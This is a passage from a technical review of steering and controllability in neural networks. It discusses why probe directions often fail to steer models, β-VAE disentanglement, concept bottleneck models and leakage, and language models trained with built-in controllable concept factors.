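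The effect is real but small, since even at the best setting the model still answered more than half of the questions wrong. It may also be specific to these questions. A probe trained on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on three other datasets, and Cho and colleagues did not test whether the steering effect carries over.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* that steering can work in one model but not in another where the factor is easier to read. They trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. Steering OLMo-3.1-32B strongly along the probe's direction made such events more or less common in its stories, as intended, with some loss of quality. The same procedure gave no comparable control over Gemma-4-31B, although probes for upcoming events were more accurate in that model. The comparison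 comes from a pilot with 30 stories per condition, so it could have missed a modest effect in Gemma.

### Competing explanations

When a push fails, several explanations are possible, and each suggests a different change to the experiment.

| Possible cause | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| The network keeps redundant copies of the factor | Push all the copies at once |
| The push is at the wrong layer | Push earlier or later |
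| Later layers compensate | Repeat the push at later layers |
| The direction was fitted for reading | Use the pattern, or a direction trained to change the output |

**Redundant copies.** Suppose ten tokens each carry a copy of c, and the output is their average. A probe on one token reads c perfectly, but adding 1 to that copy raises the output by only 0.1. Redundancy could help explain why Cho's push at every token worked while Xun's push at a single site did not, though the studies differ in many other ways. It also fits the robot case, because the cameras keep supplying evidence of the true stage of the task.

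**The push may be at the wrong layer.** A push comes too late if the network has already used the factor, and too early if the network has not yet computed it. The first-layer push on π0.5 may have been too early. The choice of layer cannot fully explain Han's failed push, because swapping the entire activation at the same layer had a large effect on the next word.

**Later compensation.** In π0.5, the later probes' readings did not change after the push. Later layers may have compensated by removing the push, or the probes may have failed to detect it. The residual stream keeps whatever is added to it until some layer removes it, and each layer's probe reads along its own direction. If the later directions are perpendicular to the push, their readings will stay flat even though the push is still there in full. Reading the later layers along the original direction would show whether the network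 had removed it, but Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report this measurement.

**Directions fitted for reading.** This explanation has the best support, from Haufe's algebra, AxBench and the instruction conflicts. Yet choosing a better direction is not always enough. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to steer with a signal that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. None of them, including the difference of means and three trained edits, consistently improved the answers. One trained edit earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, so they could have missed moderate effects.

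Correctness and task progress may also be poor targets for control because both summarise how well something is going. A direction that marks an answer as wrong need not contain the right answer, so steering along it may not correct the answer. No choice of direction can fix this. Cho's modest success suggests that changing the summary can affect performance to some degree in at least some models.

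A network may also encode a factor that its output does not depend on. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal. Sometimes a developer wants this. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a model that screens job applications and represents each applicant's gender, but should not base its decision on it. If the model behaves as it should, pushing along the gender direction will not change its decisions.

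A push can also fail to help when the output does depend on the direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that fixed pushes did not correct a language model's errors on medical questions, although erasing the linearly readable information with LEACE lowered its performance by 3.6 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that the direction is entangled with other computations the task needs, so deleting it does damage, but adding to it disturbs those computations too.

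Steering can also succeed where reading fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Cases where steering worked but the logit lens didn't find the answer were much more common than the reverse. The researchers had expected the reverse, but found it in only three of 72 combinations of task and model. In one Llama model, adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens placed it among the ten most likely tokens in under 6% of cases.

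The vector seems to specify the task, and the remaining 28 layers compute the answer, so the logit lens recovers little of the answer from the vector. A probe trained to recognise the task might well succeed, so "not decodable" here means only that the logit lens fails. The three cases out of 72 are also weak evidence of how often probe directions fail to steer, because researchers extract function vectors to change what a model does.

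## Building controllable factors in during training

Many difficulties with steering arise because developers have to find a factor in a network that wasn't trained to keep it in one place. Developers can instead train the network to represent each factor in its own place. The least demanding version uses no labels and relies on the training objective to separate the factors.

### One coordinate for each factor

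In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) call a representation disentangled if each unit responds to one of the factors that generated the data and is relatively unaffected by the others. For example, if the data are pictures of a blob on a black canvas, one unit could encode the blob's horizontal position and another its vertical position. Changing only the first unit and redrawing the picture would move the blob sideways.

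Their method builds on the variational autoencoder, or VAE. For an image x, an encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate and draws the coordinate's value at random from that normal distribution. A decoder then tries to rebuild the image from these values, z. Training a β-VAE maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution q and a standard normal distribution p. For one coordinate, this distance is

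½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the penalty is zero and the coordinate carries no information. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.1 for some image, the penalty is 3.8. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE, while a larger β penalizes information more heavily. On the blob pictures, an ordinary VAE spread the two position factors over four coordinates, and a β-VAE with β = 150 used only two.

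A large β also makes the reconstructions worse. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains why by splitting the average penalty into two parts,

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z) is the distribution of the coordinates over the whole dataset. The second part encourages the coordinates to be independent. The first is the information they hold about the image, which the decoder needs.

Burgess and colleagues suggest that a β-VAE's coordinates match factors people recognise because those factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. They gave a simplified model the true factors of some pictures of shapes and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on. It passed on position first, then size, shape and finally rotation. A β-VAE's encoder can choose a separate precision for each coordinate but not for a diagonal mixture of them, so it's efficient to give factors of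 unequal importance separate coordinates. This can't explain why horizontal and vertical position would separate, because they are equally important. Something else, perhaps the square canvas, has to fix those axes.

### Why unlabelled data cannot single out the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover the right factors from unlabelled data alone. The earlier example of height z1 and brightness z2, both normally distributed, shows why. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the mixtures

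a = (z1 − z2)/√2 and b = (z1 + z2)/√2.

If one generator draws pictures from z1 and z2, a second could start from a and b, rotate them back to z1 and z2, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. But raising a by 1 raises the height by 0.71 and lowers the brightness by 0.71, so a representation that is disentangled for one generator is entangled for the other.

The theorem also covers independent factors whose joint distribution changes under rotation. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, we can replace each with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, rotate the result by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82). The new factors are still uniform and independent, but each one depends on both of the old ones.

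A method can still succeed on real images if its built-in preferences happen to suit them. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. Settings chosen on one dataset matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another only 59% of the time. The team also found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same team, recommends using a few labels or weaker hints.

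### Factors as things an agent can change

The rotation argument assumes that the learner only observes. In *Independently Controllable Features*, Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017) let the learner act. They look for factors that some policy, a rule for choosing actions in the environment, can change without changing the others. This is control over the environment rather than over activations.

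They train an autoencoder with features f_1 to f_n and one policy for each feature. If action a turns state s into s′, the selectivity of feature k is

sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σ_j |f_j(s′) − f_j(s)| ].

It is 1 if only feature k changes. Training minimises

reconstruction error − λ Σ_k E[log sel(s, a, k)],

where policy k chooses the action in the kth term.

Suppose an agent can move a square one step right or up. If the features are x and y, a step right changes only x, so x has a selectivity of 1. If the features are (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2, either step changes both by 0.71, so neither selectivity can exceed ½. The actions therefore determine the choice of axes, which pictures alone leave open. An agent that could move only diagonally would learn the second pair instead.

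In a small grid world with four moves, the learned features tracked the square's horizontal and vertical position. A plain autoencoder also rebuilt the pictures but did not separate the two coordinates. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a longer version of the work, reports that the method still worked when the environment ignored or randomised the chosen action half the time. In a simple maze game, the researchers added the change in features that a move produces to the features of another picture. The decoder then drew the agent in its new position, so these features could be edited as well as read.

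The method fails on a factor that nobody can act on. Imagine a room where every action moves a cart by one step, changing its position x, while the daylight b differs from day to day but stays constant during a step. Two possible pairs of features describe the room equally well:

| Features | Selectivities during a step | Sum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and b | 1 and 0 | 1 | −∞ |
| x and x + b | ½ and ½ | 1 | −1.39 |

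The longer paper's objective sums the selectivities, so it scores the pairs equally, whereas the original objective sums their logarithms and scores the mixture higher. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that the method disentangles only what the agent directly controls.

A factor that changes by itself can also look controllable. If the room has a clock and the agent can wait, waiting changes only the clock's feature. That feature gets a selectivity of 1 because the formula measures what changed during an action, whether or not the action caused it. One would have to check whether the clock also advances during other actions.

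### Concept bottleneck models

If developers already know which factors matter, they can label them. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from that list alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing a layer to one neuron per concept and adding a loss for wrong concepts. They compare three ways of training g, which predicts the concepts from the input, and f, which predicts the answer from the concepts. The joint version trains g and f together on the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss. The sequential version trains g first, then f on g's predictions. The independent version trains f on the true concepts.

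A user can correct a concept while the model is in use. Suppose a model grades arthritis in knee x-rays as

ŷ = 0.5 + 1.0 × (bone spur) + 0.8 × (narrow joint),

and predicts 1 for the spur and 0.5 for the narrowing. The grade is 1.9. If a radiologist sees that the spur is only an artefact of the image and sets its value to 0, the grade falls to 0.9. The correction is bound to reach f because f has no other input.

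Koh and colleagues tested the models on knee x-rays with ten concepts and grades from 0 to 3, and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

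The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the error on the knee x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent version did best, as one would expect, since its f had learned from true values. One joint model, trained with little weight on the concepts, did slightly worse after its concepts were corrected.

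Linear probes on the standard networks recovered the concepts less accurately, with an average error of 9% on the bird attributes compared with 3% for the bottlenecks. Koh and colleagues argue that even with an accurate probe, "post-hoc analysis does not enable interventions on concepts", because it is unclear how to change one concept alone. This is too strong as a general claim, since researchers have since edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board and steered a robot's grip with directions found after training. But changing one concept without affecting others is the hard part, and a bottleneck makes it easy because overwriting one entry leaves the rest unchanged.

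This advantage depends on the bottleneck being the only route to the answer. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a developer can add a direct connection from the input to the answer. Koh and colleagues warn that this connection may carry information about the same concepts, so the answer may still partly depend on the uncorrected information after someone corrects an entry.

### What else a concept score can carry

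Even without such a connection, the concept scores themselves can carry extra information. Take four equally common bird species, of which A and B have red wings, and a network that gives these scores for "red wings":

| Species | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 |

Every score rounds to the concept's true value. But the true value only narrows the species down to two (1 bit of information), while the score identifies the species exactly (2 bits). If a user corrects B's score from 0.90 to its true value of 1, the model will probably misclassify B as A.

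Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y), so the predicted concept ĉ holds more information about the answer y than the true concept c does. It also defines leakage between concepts, where one concept's score reveals too much about another. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage arises when f receives graded scores instead of yes-or-no values. Margeloiu and others showed this for joint training in 2021, and Mahinpei and others later showed it for sequential training.

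*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the images and retraining. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images and the answers, so a model that still answers well must be passing information other than the labeled concepts through its scores. A model that learns concepts without human labels leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of it.

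A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that corrections will work. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Flags that a language model came to rely on

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, added labelled factors to an existing language model without forcing everything through a bottleneck. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 numbers in Phi-3-Mini's residual stream as flags for five topics (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming) and left the rest unconstrained. A topic's flags should be high when the reply requires knowledge of that topic and zero otherwise.

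They then trained all of the model's weights on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text, in two stages. In the first stage, the program wrote the correct flags into every layer. In the second, the model had to produce the flags itself, and the loss included a gradually increasing multiple of the squared difference between its flags and the correct ones.

Overwriting the flags changed what the model wrote. With the flags for dogs, animals and programming on, the model responded to a request for a funny story by writing about a dog learning to code. With the animals flag on and the dogs flag off, the story had owls and squirrels.

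Ye and Cui also trained linear probes at layer 10 to see whether the model kept the same information outside the flags. For the five topics, average accuracy was 82.3% on the original model and 71.9% on the trained model without its flags. For finance, which had no flag, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The model had therefore moved some of the information into the flags, but probes could still read much of it from the other numbers.

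They attribute this to efficiency, since a second copy of a factor takes up room that the model could use for something else. They also say that nothing in the training required the model to use the flags. But in the first stage, the correct flags contain information about the text to come, so the ordinary prediction loss rewards the model for using them. That may explain the control without any pressure to save space.

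The evidence for control is a set of sample stories rather than a success rate, so the reliability of the control is unknown. The flags cover five broad topics in one model. Each flag is either on or off, so the experiment doesn't show a graded response. It also doesn't measure whether setting one flag leaves unrelated parts of the reply unchanged.

### Building concepts into pretraining

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs that learned labelled concepts throughout its training. An automatic system labelled the training text using a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model represents its hidden state as

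k + u + ε,

where k is a sum of learned directions for labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for unlabelled ones, and ε is whatever remains. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the true labels.

The unlabelled part and the remainder are extra routes to the output, like the direct connection that Koh and colleagues warn about. A training penalty reduces the overlap between k and u, but it detects only linear dependence. To steer, Madsen and colleagues add a concept's direction to the hidden state at many layers, as in ordinary steering. The model uses this direction at its output, so nobody has to estimate it, but earlier layers may not respond to it in the same way. Simply subtracting a concept for publishing also made unrelated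 words such as "breakpoints" more likely, so the team now subtracts a concept only from the scores of words it favours.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, instead gave their model, Mancelle-3B, a separate control input of 844 units, built from the features of a sparse autoencoder. During training, the units describe the segment of text that the model is about to predict. The model can read the units, but the text cannot change them. Reading them can lower the prediction loss by up to the conditional mutual information I(Y; F | C), where C is the earlier text, Y the next segment and F the units, so training encourages the model to depend on them. In use, the model predicts the units itself, and an operator can override them.

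On AxBench concepts, steering was stronger in Mancelle-3B than in a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B steered with prompting, LoRA, a difference of means or a linear probe. But when the team also used the same steered conversations to train Pythia to follow steering requests in its prompt, Pythia beat Mancelle. Mancelle's separate input was more useful when other text worked against the steering. With prompts designed to undo the steering, Mancelle kept 92% of its concept score, compared with 85% for the specially trained Pythia and 26% for a prompted Qwen2.5-3B. Direct edits to the activations weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as they did the other methods.

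*Controlla* (Murthy, Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) trains small additions to a frozen image generator that represent a person's identity and emotion as two separate vectors, so an operator can change the emotion while holding the identity vector fixed. One of the training losses pushes the vectors towards being perpendicular, which is a weaker condition than independence. For example, the vectors (s, 0) and (0, s) are perpendicular for every s, but s can be read from either one. *Controlla* therefore also uses losses that tie each vector to a map of related emotions or identities, and it reports better preservation of identity than with existing methods.

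### The cost in performance

Building controllable factors into a model can make it worse even when nobody is steering it. In this table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | Compared with | Result without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini with 16 flag dimensions | The original model | Perplexity 11.16, up from 11.04 |
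| Phi-3-Mini with 128 flag dimensions | The original model | Perplexity 12.22, up from 11.04 |
| Steerling-8B | Similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute | Benchmark average about 10% lower |
| Mancelle-3B | Fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B | 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% |

The last two rows do not isolate the effect of control on performance. The models compared with Steerling used more compute, and Castillo and colleagues attribute Mancelle's lower scores to repeating its training data almost ten times. Madsen and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by training models with and without the concept module at matched levels of compute. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow over a thousandfold range of compute.

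A model without built-in factors performs normally until someone steers it, but steering can then make its replies much worse, as it did with Gemma's maths scores. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that, across all its models and methods, the success rate rose and then fell as steering strength increased, because more and more replies were oversteered. It therefore makes sense to leave the model as it is if it will only be steered occasionally. A built-in factor is easier to justify if operators need it constantly, or if it has to withstand prompts that push the other way.

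Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to train Mancelle without repetition would take about half as much compute as the training itself. An operator who later wants to use a concept that has no unit must combine existing units. The team trained a small model to produce these combinations from a one-sentence description of the concept. On new concepts, its combinations had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 with those computed from labelled examples, which are harder to obtain.
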